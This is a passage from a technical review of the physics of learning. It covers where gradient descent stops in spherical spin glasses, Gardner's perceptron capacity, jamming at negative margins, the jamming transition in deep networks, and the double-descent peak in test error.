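Counting critical points does not determine where descent stops, because an algorithm need not end at the most common kind of minimum. In 1993, Leticia Cugliandolo and Jorge Kurchan found where it stops for the spherical spin glass with a single value of $p$, which physicists call the pure model, by solving the dynamics of an infinitely large system. In their solution, as Folena and Zamponi (2023) recount in *On weak ergodicity breaking in mean-field spin glasses*, the system ages forever, loses all memory of its starting point and approaches the threshold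 energy. At that energy the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero, so the minima are only just stable, and physicists call them marginal.

The threshold is also the limit for better algorithms in the pure model. Folena and Zamponi give a formula for the lowest energy that an algorithm can reach if it computes the gradient a fixed number of times. This energy is $-\int_0^1\sqrt{f''(q)}\,dq$, where $f(q)$ is the covariance of the energy per spin between two configurations with overlap $q$. In the pure model $f(q)=q^p$, and this equals $-E_\infty$.

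Mixed models, whose energy sums interactions among groups of different sizes, behave differently. They are relevant to networks because *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) derives one from residual networks, where shortcuts let a signal skip layers, so paths contain different numbers of weights.

In a pure model, the energy of a critical point fixes the position of its semicircle of eigenvalues, so marginal minima occur only at the threshold. In a mixed model they occur over a range of energies, so descent towards them could end at different energies. Folena, Franz and Ricci-Tersenghi (2019), in *Rethinking mean-field glassy dynamics and its relation with the energy landscape*, studied this for a mixture of 3-spin and 4-spin interactions with $f(q)=\tfrac12(q^3+q^4)$. They started the system from equilibrium at a chosen temperature, rather than at random, and followed gradient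 descent by numerically solving the equations for an infinite system.

When the starting temperature was high, the energy approached the classical threshold, which is −1.6905 for this mixture. When the starting temperature was below about 0.91, the energy fell below the threshold, and the final state remained correlated with the starting one. Starting points prepared between 0.805 and about 0.91 are easy to obtain, because the system can still reach equilibrium in a reasonable time above 0.805. In the pure 3-spin model, preparing the starting point this way made no difference. A good starting point can thus improve the result of plain descent, contrary to what physicists had inferred from the pure model.

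Folena and Zamponi then returned to random starts and varied the mixture more widely. They found that descent stopped above the classical threshold, and further above it as the difference between the two group sizes grew. The final minima were still marginal, and some memory of the random start seemed to persist. For certain mixtures the classical formula puts the threshold below the ground state, where no configuration exists, so it cannot give the stopping energy in general. Their calculations cover only a finite time, however, and the final energies are extrapolations.

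Kent-Dobias (2024), in *On the topology of solutions to random continuous constraint satisfaction problems*, proposes a different end point for random starts. Consider all configurations at exactly one energy. According to his calculation, as the energy decreases this set breaks into many disconnected pieces at

$$E_{\mathrm{sh}}=-\sqrt{4f(1)\Big(1-\frac{f(1)}{f'(1)}\Big)},$$

which he calls the shattering energy. (The method comes from his study of solution sets of random equations, a subject of a later section.) In the pure model it equals the threshold energy. In mixed models it is higher, and he conjectures that descent from a random start ends there.

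For the mixture that Folena, Franz and Ricci-Tersenghi studied, the formula gives −1.6903. The threshold is −1.6905, and the difference is far too small to detect in their numerical solution. The two values are further apart for a mixture of 3-spin and 12-spin interactions from Folena and Zamponi's set. With the energy scaled as before, so that $f(1)=1$, the threshold is −1.83 and the shattering energy is −1.77. Kent-Dobias compared his formula with their data and found the evidence "compelling but inconclusive". The energies extrapolated from the data differ from the shattering energy by about as much as the two extrapolation methods differ from each other, so settling the question will require longer numerical solutions or an exact one.

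## The perceptron with continuous weights

A perceptron with random labels has separate constraints and an adjustable load, both of which disappear when a deep network is mapped to a spherical spin glass. It is also simple enough that in 1988 Elizabeth Gardner could calculate the load above which it has no solutions.

Its $N$ weights are real numbers with $\sum_i w_i^2=N$, so the weight vector lies on a sphere of radius $\sqrt N$. The inputs, which physicists call patterns, have independent standard Gaussian components, and there are $P=\alpha N$ of them. The labels are random, and as on the circle we can take them all to be $+1$. The constraints are then

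$$\frac{w\cdot\xi^\mu}{\sqrt N}\ \ge\ \kappa .$$

For any fixed $w$, the left-hand side is a standard Gaussian variable. Each pattern therefore rules out a fraction $\Phi(\kappa)$ of the sphere, where $\Phi(\kappa)$ is the probability that such a variable falls below $\kappa$. This fraction is 50% at $\kappa=0$, 84% at $\kappa=1$ and 16% at $\kappa=-1$.

### Gardner's calculation

Gardner wanted the fraction $Z$ of the sphere that satisfies all the constraints, or rather the typical value of its logarithm. Winer and Herderschee (2025), in *A Jammed Parisi Ansatz*, set out the steps. $Z^n$ is the probability that $n$ randomly chosen weight vectors all satisfy the same constraints. Because the patterns are independent, its average over the patterns is a product of $P$ equal factors. Each factor is the probability $F(Q)$ that $n$ Gaussian numbers, one for each weight vector, all exceed $\kappa$.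 The correlations between these numbers are the overlaps between the weight vectors, which form a matrix $Q$. Adding the volume of weight space that has these overlaps gives an average of order

$$\exp\Big\{N\Big[\tfrac12\ln\det Q+\alpha\ln F(Q)\Big]\Big\},$$

and when $N$ is large, a single choice of $Q$ dominates.

Gardner assumed that every pair of copies has the same overlap $q$ and took $n$ to zero. In the notation of El Alaoui and Sellke (2020), in *Algorithmic pure states for the negative spherical perceptron*, the typical value of $\frac1N\ln Z$ is then

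$$\min_q\left\{\alpha\,\Big\langle\ln H\Big(\frac{\kappa-\sqrt q\,z}{\sqrt{1-q}}\Big)\Big\rangle_z+\frac{q}{2(1-q)}+\frac12\ln(1-q)\right\},$$

where $H(x)=1-\Phi(x)$ and the average is over a standard Gaussian $z$. (One would expect a maximum here. The minimum is a peculiarity of the limit $n\to0$.) The minimising $q$ is the overlap between two typical solutions. It is zero without constraints and rises with the load, because the solutions get closer together.

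At capacity, $q$ reaches 1 and the solutions have shrunk to a point. To find where this happens, note that for $q$ near 1 the logarithm is about $-(\kappa-z)^2/2(1-q)$ when $z<\kappa$ and close to zero otherwise. With $t=-z$ and $Dt$ for the standard Gaussian weight $e^{-t^2/2}dt/\sqrt{2\pi}$, the expression in braces becomes approximately

$$\frac{1}{2(1-q)}\left[1-\alpha\int_{-\kappa}^{\infty}Dt\,(t+\kappa)^2\right].$$

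While the bracket is positive, the expression grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1, so the minimum lies at some smaller $q$ and solutions exist. Once the bracket is negative, the expression falls to minus infinity, which means that the typical volume is zero. The change of sign gives the capacity,

$$\alpha_c(\kappa)=\frac{1}{\displaystyle\int_{-\kappa}^{\infty}Dt\,(t+\kappa)^2}.$$

At $\kappa=0$, the integral is half the variance of a standard Gaussian, or $\tfrac12$, so the capacity is 2, meaning that a perceptron can typically fit two random labels per weight. Requiring a margin of 1 reduces the capacity to 0.52.

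Thomas Cover had already proved the value 2 in 1965 by counting the labelings that have a solution. In $N$ dimensions their number is $2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}$, which is exactly half of all $2^P$ labelings when $P=2N$. As $N$ grows, the fraction of labelings with a solution drops from nearly one to nearly zero over a narrower range of loads around 2. Cover's count does not extend to positive margins, but mathematicians have since confirmed Gardner's formula for them in three ways.

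### Why negative margins are harder

When $\kappa\ge0$, we can let the weights lie inside the sphere as well as on it. The constraints then define a convex set, meaning one that contains the line segment between any two of its points, and standard methods find a point in it efficiently. If that point lies inside the sphere, we can scale it up to the surface. This multiplies every $w\cdot\xi^\mu$ by the same factor above 1, so the constraints still hold because the margin is non-negative.

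This method fails when $\kappa<0$, because the centre of the sphere satisfies every constraint and moving outwards can violate them. Montanari, Zhong and Zhou (2021), in *Tractability from overparametrization*, describe the task as finding the longest vector in a polytope (a region with flat faces), which is a non-convex problem. With a positive margin, the task is to find the shortest vector in a polytope that excludes the origin, which is convex.

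The circle from the first section shows how solutions can separate. Inputs at 60 and 240 degrees have no common solution at zero margin. Suppose we relax the constraints to require only that the cosine of the angle between weights and input be at least −0.5. The first input then rules out the arc from 180 to 300 degrees, and the second rules out the arc from 0 to 120. Two separate arcs of solutions remain, from 120 to 180 and from 300 to 360 degrees. In many dimensions, removing a few small caps from a sphere leaves the rest connected. Winer and Herderschee compare the constraints to discs scattered over a surface. As discs are added, the uncovered region first stays in one piece, then breaks up, and finally disappears piece by piece.

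Gardner's formula assumes a single overlap $q$ between solutions, but this assumption fails for negative margins near capacity. Mihailo Stojnic proved in 2013 that the formula still gives an upper bound on the capacity. To get the exact value, physicists need full replica symmetry breaking, in which overlaps take a continuous range of values and a function replaces the number $q$. They compute this function by solving partial differential equations numerically.

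### Jamming

In *The simplest model of jamming* (2015), Franz and Parisi showed that the negative-margin perceptron is also a problem about packing spheres. Place an obstacle at the point $-\xi^\mu$ for each pattern, with the patterns scaled to length $\sqrt N$. The squared distance from the weight vector to this obstacle is

$$|w+\xi^\mu|^2=2N+2\,w\cdot\xi^\mu,$$

so the constraint holds exactly when the distance is at least $\sqrt{2N+2\kappa\sqrt N}$. The weights behave like one particle that must not overlap any of $P$ fixed spherical obstacles. Raising the margin inflates the obstacles, and raising the load adds more of them. At capacity the particle can no longer move, which physicists call jamming. In a real packing all the spheres can move, and each pair of them contributes a constraint.

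At jamming, some constraints, called contacts, hold with equality and keep the solution in place. For negative margins, the number of contacts equals the number of weights, a property called isostaticity. This is because the longest vector in the polytope always ends at a corner, and exactly $N$ faces meet at a corner of a random polytope in $N$ dimensions. The shortest vector can end in the middle of a face, so a solution with a positive margin needs fewer contacts. Franz and Parisi's distribution of gaps gives $\alpha_c(\kappa)\Phi(\kappa)N$ contacts, which is about $0.44N$ at $\kappa=1$ and exactly $N$ at $\kappa=0$. Physicists call a system with fewer contacts than degrees of freedom hypostatic. In a packing of spheres in three dimensions, isostaticity means six contacts per sphere on average.

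An isostatic configuration is easily disturbed. Each contact pushes on the weights with some force $F$, a Lagrange multiplier that measures how strongly the constraint limits the solution. Open the weakest contact by a small distance $s$ and keep the others closed. With $N$ contacts, only one movement of the weights does this. Franz and Parisi calculate that it changes the squared length of the vector by

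$$-Fs+ANs^2,$$

where $A$ is a constant. Once $s$ exceeds $F/(AN)$, the vector is longer than it was at the start, which amounts to a solution with a better margin. The jammed configuration is therefore stable only if some other constraint stops the movement first, and this requires enough constraints with very small gaps.

Suppose that the density of forces vanishes as $F^\theta$ for small forces, and that the density of gaps $h$ grows as $h^{-\gamma}$ for small gaps. The smallest force is then of order $N^{-1/(1+\theta)}$ and the smallest gap of order $N^{-1/(1-\gamma)}$, so stability requires

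$$\gamma\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2+\theta}.$$

The calculation with full replica symmetry breaking gives $\gamma=0.41269$ and $\theta=0.42311$. With these values, the right-hand side also equals 0.41269, so the configuration is marginally stable.

These exponents match those computed earlier for hard spheres in infinitely many dimensions, because the two problems lead to the same equations close to jamming. They are also compatible with measurements on packings in two or more dimensions. Franz and Parisi tested them on perceptrons with 50 to 400 weights. They started with a margin too strict to satisfy, minimised the violations, and relaxed the margin until the remaining energy was about $10^{-12}$. The small forces followed the predicted power law, although the search did not reach the theoretical capacity.

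For positive margins, the density of gaps is finite at zero instead of following this power law. Isostaticity alone does not produce the power law. Franz and Parisi dropped the requirement that the weights lie on a sphere and added a random offset to each constraint, which turned the task into a linear programming problem, which is convex. Its jammed solutions are isostatic and marginal in the replica calculation, but the gap density stays finite. They conclude that the power laws are tied to the break-up of the solution set.

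*Universality of the SAT-UNSAT (jamming) threshold in non-convex continuous constraint satisfaction problems* (Franz, Parisi and colleagues, 2017) conjectures that the same exponents hold for a large class of non-convex problems with continuous variables. It also describes the loss just beyond capacity, with half the squared violation as the penalty. At a minimum there, the number of violated constraints per weight, $c$, jumps to a positive value. In the limit of jamming, a fraction $1-c$ of the Hessian's eigenvalues is zero when $c<1$. At $c=1$, the isostatic case, the Hessian is on the verge of having zero eigenvalues and many of its eigenvalues are very small, so the loss is nearly flat in many directions around the network's best weights.

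### The solution set below capacity

Well below capacity, replica symmetry holds even for negative margins. *The star-shaped space of solutions of the spherical negative perceptron* (Annesi, Lauditi and colleagues, 2023) studies how solutions connect in this regime by following the shortest path on the sphere between pairs of typical solutions. At $\kappa=-0.5$ and $\alpha=1$, this path always leaves the solution set.

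The cause is the curvature of the sphere. The midpoint of the straight line between two solutions satisfies every constraint but lies inside the sphere. Lengthening it to reach the surface makes negative values of $w\cdot\xi^\mu$ more negative, and some of them fall below the required margin. If the two solutions satisfy the constraints with more room to spare, these values can decrease without crossing the margin. Annesi and colleagues found that the barrier between two solutions shrinks as their common margin rises from −0.5, and that it vanishes above a certain value.

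Typical solutions can still be joined by a detour through a solution with zero margin, which exists at loads below 2. We assume that its overlap with a given solution of margin $\kappa<0$ is not negative. A point on the straight line between the two, with a share $t$ of the zero-margin solution, has $w\cdot\xi^\mu/\sqrt N$ of at least $(1-t)\kappa$ on every pattern and a length of at least $(1-t)\sqrt N$. Rescaling it to the sphere therefore leaves a margin of at least $\kappa$, so the rescaled path contains only solutions.

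Annesi and colleagues calculated that, in their example, a margin of about −0.171 is enough for a solution to have a direct path to almost every other solution. They call these high-margin solutions the kernel. Two ordinary solutions can connect in two steps by going through the kernel, and a set with such a centre is called star-shaped.

Different algorithms reach different parts of the star, so whether the solutions are connected depends on how they are found. Simulated annealing with slow cooling found solutions close to the typical ones. Stochastic gradient descent with the cross-entropy loss found more robust solutions, and the direct paths between solutions from independent runs had no barriers. The classic perceptron algorithm with small steps found less robust solutions than annealing did. As the load increased, barriers to the kernel appeared first for the perceptron algorithm, then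 for annealing, close to where replica symmetry breaks, and last for gradient descent.

Replica symmetry breaking does not show whether the solution set is connected either. In *Structure of solutions to continuous constraint satisfaction problems*, Kent-Dobias (2026) points out that the usual calculation cannot distinguish several separate pieces from one connected piece with a complicated shape. He uses two different ways of counting the spheres that fit into the solution set, and the ratio of the two counts constrains the set's shape. For the perceptron, he finds at least two regimes, one in which a graph drawn through the solution set has many loops and one in which it resembles a tree.

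### What algorithms can reach

Montanari and colleagues proved that a very simple algorithm solves the negative-margin problem when the load is low enough. It chooses a random direction $v$ and then looks for the vector that extends furthest along $v$, subject to all the constraints and a maximum length. This is a convex problem. If the result has the maximum length, it is a solution. In the limit of large $N$, the algorithm succeeds when

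$$\alpha<\frac{1}{\Phi(\kappa)}$$

and fails above this load. Since a random weight vector violates $\alpha N\Phi(\kappa)$ constraints on average, the condition means that it violates fewer constraints than there are weights.

| Margin κ | Load up to which the simple algorithm works | Upper bound on capacity from Gardner's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 3.24 | 4.77 |
| −1 | 6.30 | 13.3 |
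| −1.5 | 15.0 | 43.8 |

The true capacity lies between the two columns. Montanari and colleagues proved that for very negative margins it approaches $\ln|\kappa|/\Phi(\kappa)$, far below the $\kappa^2/2\Phi(\kappa)$ given by Gardner's formula. The capacity exceeds the range of the simple algorithm by a factor of about $\ln|\kappa|$, which grows slowly but without limit. Their result confirms the practitioners' rule of thumb that adding weights eventually makes the data easy to fit. It leaves open whether a better algorithm could reach the capacity.

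They also let the labels depend partly on a hidden direction, which makes prediction possible. Their bounds suggest that the solutions then vary widely in test error, while the one the simple algorithm selects predicts well. Its predictions improve when the margin is more negative, even though the constraints are then easier to satisfy.

El Alaoui and Sellke designed an algorithm for loads closer to capacity. It builds up a weight vector in small steps that follow the hierarchy of overlaps in full replica symmetry breaking. They proved that it works wherever the overlaps between typical solutions fill an interval without a gap, but nobody has proved that this condition holds at any load and margin. The output lies inside the sphere, at radius $\sqrt{\bar q N}$, where $\bar q$ is the largest overlap. When the margin is negative, scaling it up to the sphere can violate constraints. El Alaoui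 and Sellke expect $\bar q$ to approach 1 at capacity, so the output should be almost a solution there.

Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi (2024), in *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks*, calculated where the condition should hold. When the margin is close enough to zero, the overlaps have no gap from the onset of symmetry breaking to capacity. At more negative margins, a gap can open before capacity. But a gap between typical solutions does not make a problem unsolvable. One can sometimes add patterns or raise the margin until the harder problem has no gap, then solve that problem, and the solution also satisfies the original constraints. The overlap gap property is a stronger condition, because it concerns all pairs of solutions rather than only typical ones.

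They then ran gradient descent at margins of −0.5 and −1.5, for up to two million steps. In both cases it stopped finding solutions at constraint densities clearly below capacity, and its success rate dropped more sharply with more weights. Gradient descent falls short whether or not the overlaps between typical solutions have a gap, so the gap cannot be the cause. According to *Parametric RDT approach to computational gap of symmetric binary perceptron* (2026), determining how large this shortfall is for the best possible algorithm remains "an extraordinary challenge".

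### Adding a hidden layer

A hidden layer makes the problem non-convex even at zero margin. In *Jamming in multilayer supervised learning models*, Franz, Hwang and Urbani (2018) asked whether a hidden layer also changes the jamming exponents. Each hidden neuron received a separate part of the input, and only the weights into the hidden layer were trainable. They compared three ways of combining the hidden neurons: multiplying their signals (a parity machine), adding them after a smooth saturating function (a soft committee), and adding rectified linear units.

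In such a network, a constraint depends on the signals of several hidden neurons at once, and the equations have one dimension for each neuron. In simulations, the forces and gaps still followed the same power laws as in the perceptron, with $\theta$ near 0.42 and $\gamma$ near 0.41. Franz, Hwang and Urbani explain this by looking at the boundary between right and wrong answers in the space of hidden signals. Close to jamming, only the distance from this boundary affects the singular behavior, so the problem is effectively one-dimensional, as in the perceptron.

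Jamming was isostatic at every load tested in the parity and ReLU networks. In the soft committee, it was isostatic only above a load of about 1.75 and hypostatic below, where replica symmetry holds. The shared exponents therefore depend on isostaticity and replica symmetry breaking, which a network may lack. In a study published at the same time, discussed in the next section, networks with all layers trainable appeared to be hypostatic.

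Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi calculated the capacity of similar networks with infinitely many hidden neurons, fixed output weights and random labels. Here $\alpha$ is the number of examples divided by the number of weights into the hidden layer. With infinitely many hidden neurons, the equations have the same form as the perceptron's, except that a function of $q$ replaces each overlap $q$. This function depends on the activation function, which each hidden neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs.

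They approximated full replica symmetry breaking with 100 levels of nested groups. Because the equations are hard to handle at capacity, they calculated how strongly the volume of solutions responds to a change in the margin below capacity. This response should diverge as $1/(\alpha_c-\alpha)$, so they estimated the capacity by extrapolating its inverse linearly to zero. The form of the divergence is not yet proved, but the numerical solutions agree with it.

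| Activation function | Symmetry breaking begins | Capacity, single overlap | Capacity, one level of groups | Capacity, full symmetry breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.721 | 2.934 | 2.664 | 2.650 |
| Tanh | 1.753 | 2.356 | 2.306 | 2.305 |
| Error function | 1.720 | 2.451 | 2.375 | 2.373 |
| Swish | 1.806 | 2.424 | 2.386 | 2.384 |

A hidden layer of ReLUs raises the capacity from the perceptron's 2 to 2.65, and the other functions raise it less. Gardner's single-overlap assumption overestimates the ReLU capacity by 11%, but allowing one level of groups reduces the error to about 0.5%. Full symmetry breaking therefore matters much more for the exponents at jamming than for the capacity.

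Gradient descent again failed to reach capacity in ReLU networks with 100 hidden neurons and up to 4,000 weights. Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi suspect that it tends towards highly atypical solutions, which become inaccessible before the typical ones disappear. They leave open whether other algorithms have the same limitation.

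## Jamming in deep networks

In the multilayer networks of the previous section, only the weights into a single hidden layer could change. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, extended the jamming comparison to fully connected networks with several trainable hidden layers. They claimed that such a network undergoes a sharp transition as its size changes and the data stay fixed. Training stops at a positive loss if the network has fewer than a critical number of weights $N^*$, and fits every example if it has more. This would explain why a small network aged like a glass in the experiments of Baity-Jesi and colleagues, while large ones did not.

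Their main loss was the quadratic hinge loss, which turns classification into constraint satisfaction exactly. For a network with output $f_w$, let

$$\Delta_\mu=\epsilon-y^\mu f_w(\xi^\mu),\qquad L(w)=\frac1P\sum_{\Delta_\mu>0}\tfrac12\,\Delta_\mu^2 .$$

The weights violate constraint $\mu$ when $\Delta_\mu$ is positive. Because the constraint requires a margin $\epsilon$, which Geiger and colleagues set to ½, a network can give the right answer and still violate it. The exact value of $\epsilon$ matters little, since the weights can grow until the output is large enough to meet the margin.

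### Counting constraints at a minimum

Suppose training has stopped at a local minimum where the weights violate $N_\Delta$ constraints. If the loss is almost zero, each of these constraints has $\Delta_\mu\approx0$. Each such equation reduces the dimension of the set of possible weights by one, so $N$ weights can satisfy at most $N$ independent equations, and $N_\Delta\le N$.

Stability gives a limit in the other direction. At a local minimum of a smooth loss, no direction may curve downwards. The Hessian of the hinge loss is a sum of two terms:

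$$H=\underbrace{\frac1P\sum_{\Delta_\mu>0}\nabla\Delta_\mu\,\nabla\Delta_\mu^{\mathsf T}}_{H_0}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac1P\sum_{\Delta_\mu>0}\Delta_\mu\,\nabla^2\Delta_\mu}_{H_p}.$$

$H_0$ never contributes downward curvature. It is zero along any direction that leaves all the violated constraints unchanged to first order, and there are at least $N-N_\Delta$ independent directions of this kind. $H_p$ can have negative eigenvalues, say $N_-$ of them. If $N-N_\Delta$ and $N_-$ add up to more than $N$, the two sets of directions must have at least one direction in common. Along it, $H_0$ is zero and $H_p$ is negative, so the loss falls and the point is not a minimum. Every trap must therefore satisfy

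$$N_\Delta\ \ge\ N_- .$$

For the circle in the first section, the three constraints violated on the plateau between 210 and 270 degrees contribute $+1.5$ to the curvature through $H_0$ and $-1.5$ through $H_p$ (leaving out the factor $1/P$), which is why the loss there is flat.

Now assume that a fixed fraction $C_0$ of the eigenvalues of $H_p$ is negative, so that $N_-=C_0N$. There are only $P$ constraints, so a trap requires $C_0N\le P$, and a network with more than $P/C_0$ weights has no traps. For example, with $C_0=\tfrac12$ and 10,000 weights, a trap has to violate at least 5,000 constraints, so a network trained on 4,000 examples has no traps.

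The weak point is $C_0$, which Geiger and colleagues argue equals ½ for ReLU networks with random labels. Reversing the signs of both the output weights and all the labels leaves the loss unchanged, and with random labels both versions are equally likely, so they deduce that positive and negative eigenvalues are equally common. This assumes that the sizes of the violations are independent of the curvature of the output, which is plausible in a large network but unproved. They measured $C_0\approx0.43$ in networks with tanh neurons. For other architectures and data, $C_0$ has to be measured after training.

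A ReLU's output has a kink at zero, so the loss can have a minimum at the bottom of a crease, even along directions where the Hessian has negative curvature. Geiger and colleagues found kinks along 21% to 25% of the directions near the transition. Subtracting these from the 50% with negative curvature gives the weaker limits $N_\Delta\ge N/4$ and $N^*\le4P$.

The argument also counts only weights that affect the output. If one layer of ReLUs is silent on all the data, the output is a constant, so the effective number of weights is one, however many the network has. If the neurons are linear, the effective number is at most the input dimension plus one. Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2019), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, measured the effective number in properly initialised networks of constant width. It was smaller than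 $N$ only by the number of hidden neurons, because multiplying the weights into a ReLU by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the output unchanged. They also exclude data sets that contain the same input with two different labels, because the two contributions to $H_p$ can cancel while the loss stays positive.

### Ellipses instead of spheres

In a packing, the overlap between two particles corresponds to $\Delta_\mu$. If two spheres overlap slightly and one moves at right angles to the line between their centres, the distance between the centres increases by Pythagoras' theorem, so the overlap shrinks. For spheres, every eigenvalue of $H_p$ is therefore negative, and $N_-=N$. The two limits together then require $N_\Delta=N$, which is the isostatic jamming of the perceptron with a negative margin.

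When the particles are ellipses, turning one can push it further into its neighbour. $H_p$ then also has positive eigenvalues, $N_-$ is smaller than $N$, and the particles can jam with fewer contacts than degrees of freedom. Deep networks are similar, since changing the weights can bend the output towards the right answer or away from it. Geiger and colleagues therefore expected deep networks to show hypostatic jamming, with $N_\Delta<N$.

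The loss should then have flat directions near jamming, as in a hypostatic perceptron, because $H_p$ vanishes as the violations do. This leaves only $H_0$, which has $N-N_\Delta$ eigenvalues at exactly zero. The theory of hypostatic packings predicts a gap between these and a continuous range of positive eigenvalues, whereas packed spheres have no such gap.

### Locating the transition

Geiger and colleagues first used random inputs on a sphere with random labels. They started with a network wide enough to fit all the examples and narrowed it at fixed depth until training failed. After long training, $N^*$ was proportional to the number of examples.

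To examine the transition closely, they trained ReLU networks with about 8,000 weights and two, three or five hidden layers for 10 million steps, varying the number of examples. Training reached zero loss below a load of 2.8 examples per weight. Above 2.9, it ended with more than 0.7 violated constraints per weight. Between these loads the networks were still changing when training stopped, as expected near a critical point, where relaxation becomes very slow. Spigler and colleagues list the results of one such series with three hidden layers, in which 37 runs ended with no violated constraints and 74 with more than 0.4 per weight. Most of the other runs ended with one to four violations in total, which they attribute to limited numerical precision.

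So the number of violated constraints jumps from zero to about $0.75N$ at $N^*$, but the number of wrong answers does not jump. Just below $N^*$, the network violates thousands of constraints by tiny amounts, nearly always by giving a correct answer with slightly too little margin.

These figures also show that the theoretical limit is loose. A load of 2.85 means that $N^*$ is about $0.35P$, while the argument rules out traps only above $4P$. Between these two sizes, which differ by a factor of more than eleven, training succeeds but the argument does not explain why. About a factor of three in this gap arises because there are 0.75 violated constraints per weight at the transition, rather than the minimum of 0.25. The rest comes from replacing $N_\Delta$ by $P$, although only about a quarter of all constraints are violated.

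For a given number of weights, depth made almost no difference to how many random labels a network could fit. When Geiger and colleagues plotted violated constraints against loss, the results for all three depths fell on one curve. Mathematicians have proved that deep networks can represent some functions with far fewer weights than shallow ones, but these proofs do not show that training finds such weights. Geiger and colleagues suggest that depth may help only in architectures that exploit structure in the data, such as convolutional networks.

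Geiger and colleagues also tested real data, training networks to decide whether an MNIST digit is odd or even. They reduced each image to its ten principal components, the combinations of pixels that vary most across the data set, so that the first layer would not contain most of the weights. A network with five hidden layers of 30 neurons (3,900 weights) again showed a jump, this time to about 0.5 violated constraints per weight. $N^*$ was again nearly independent of depth, but it was much smaller than for random labels and grew more slowly than the number of images. They could not tell whether it would keep growing or level off. No theory predicts $N^*$ for structured data, so the linear limit is of little use for estimating how large a network a real task needs.

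The measured Hessians agreed with the hypostatic picture. For both random labels and MNIST, $H_0$ had the predicted peak at zero, separated by a gap from a continuous range of eigenvalues. With 0.75 violated constraints per weight, a quarter of the directions of $H_0$ are flat. In the full Hessian of ReLU networks, a small contribution from $H_p$ blurred the peak, and about 10% of the eigenvalues were negative. Either kinks were holding the weights in place along those directions, or training had not yet reached a minimum. Results from tanh networks support the explanation based on kinks, because these networks have no kinks and had few negative eigenvalues. One with 2,232 weights had 11 after 10 million steps and six after 100 million.

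Small violations and small gaps also followed power laws here, with exponents of about 0.3 and 0.2 for ReLUs, compared with 0.42 and 0.41 for the perceptron. The tanh exponents differed from both sets, and Geiger and colleagues had no theory for any of them.

### How training affects the threshold

$N^*$ shifted slightly with the optimiser, batch size and step-size schedule, just as the density at which particles jam depends on how they are packed. It is therefore an algorithmic threshold, and the satisfiability threshold may lie at a higher load. Geiger and colleagues infer that networks just below $N^*$ get trapped during training.

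Training time has a larger effect. With many examples and short training, some errors always remained and the researchers found no transition. In *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning*, Geiger, Petrini and Wyart (2020) mapped the threshold for networks with two hidden layers on 5,000 images from MNIST and 5,000 from CIFAR-10. The threshold changed with the training time and with the size of the network's output at the start of training. Networks generally needed fewer weights to fit the data in settings where they predicted better.

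The choice of loss affects how sharp the transition looks. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues found nearly the same $N^*$ for random labels with cross-entropy as with the hinge loss. But cross-entropy never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing after the network has fitted its data, and stopping at any finite time blurs the transition. In practice, the hinge loss seems to work about as well as cross-entropy. When they used it in a strong CIFAR-10 classifier, the test error was between 3.61% and 3.82% in three runs, compared with 3.72% for cross-entropy.

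### The peak in test error

A network with barely enough weights to fit its data predicts badly. Spigler and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 MNIST images and varied the width from 1 to 3,000 neurons. As the networks grew, the test error first fell, then rose to a sharp peak at $N^*$ weights, then declined slowly for as long as they added weights. The peaks for the three data sets lined up when they divided the number of weights by $N^*$.

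Other researchers had already seen such peaks, including Madhu Advani and Andrew Saxe, who reported one in 2017 for a two-layer network that learned from a teacher. The fall, rise and second fall of the test error soon became known as double descent. In regression, the peak occurs where the number of weights equals the number of examples. Spigler and colleagues showed that in classification it occurs at the jamming transition instead, where these two numbers can differ greatly.

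Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, proposed an explanation based on the size of the output. Imagine that we hold the typical size of the output fixed. A network just above $N^*$ could then fit its data only with a very small margin, which they take to be proportional to $N-N^*$. The hinge loss demands a fixed margin, however, so training has to enlarge the output until the small margin becomes big enough. The size of the output therefore grows as

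$$\|f_N\|\ \sim\ \frac{1}{N-N^*}.$$

Their measurements fit this law, although they adjusted $N^*$ to get the best straight lines. They conclude that the differences between networks trained from different random initial weights also become very large near $N^*$, and that these differences raise the test error.

The growth of the output alone cannot cause the peak, because the predicted class depends only on the output's sign. The boundary between the two classes must also become more erratic. Geiger, Jacot and colleagues infer this from the growth of the output but do not derive it.

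They have a more detailed account of the slow decline that follows. In a very wide network, each weight barely moves during training, and the output responds to the weights almost linearly. The result then depends on a function called the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. With $h$ neurons per layer, the kernel varies randomly from one initialisation to the next by about $1/\sqrt h$. Since $N$ is proportional to $h^2$, this makes the outputs vary by about $N^{-1/4}$. A small random shift of the class boundary improves some answers and spoils others, and to first order the two effects cancel on average. The remaining effect is proportional to the square of the shift, so the excess test error should fall as $N^{-1/2}$, which means that halving it takes about four times as many weights.

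If random variation is to blame, averaging should remove it. Geiger, Jacot and colleagues averaged the outputs of 20 networks trained on MNIST from different starting weights. Beyond $N^*$, the test error of the average was almost independent of network size. They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, using convolutional networks with 2 to 2,048 filters per layer. Training began to succeed just below 28 filters. With 40 to 64 filters, single networks reached an accuracy of 67% to 72%, while averages of 20 reached more than 80%. The widest single networks reached only about 77.5%. So averaging several networks of moderate size gives most of the benefit of very large ones. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, a 2024 review, repeats this finding alongside the limit on $N^*$.

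Early stopping also removes the peak. Spigler and colleagues compared the final test error with the lowest test error at any earlier time, and the two differed strongly only near $N^*$. They chose the stopping time using the test data; in practice, this would require a separate data set. Geiger, Petrini and Wyart add that weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the noise from small batches also prevent the output from diverging. They found the peak at all three initial output sizes they examined, both where the weights barely moved and where the network learned new features of the data.

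### Theorems and counterexamples for wide networks

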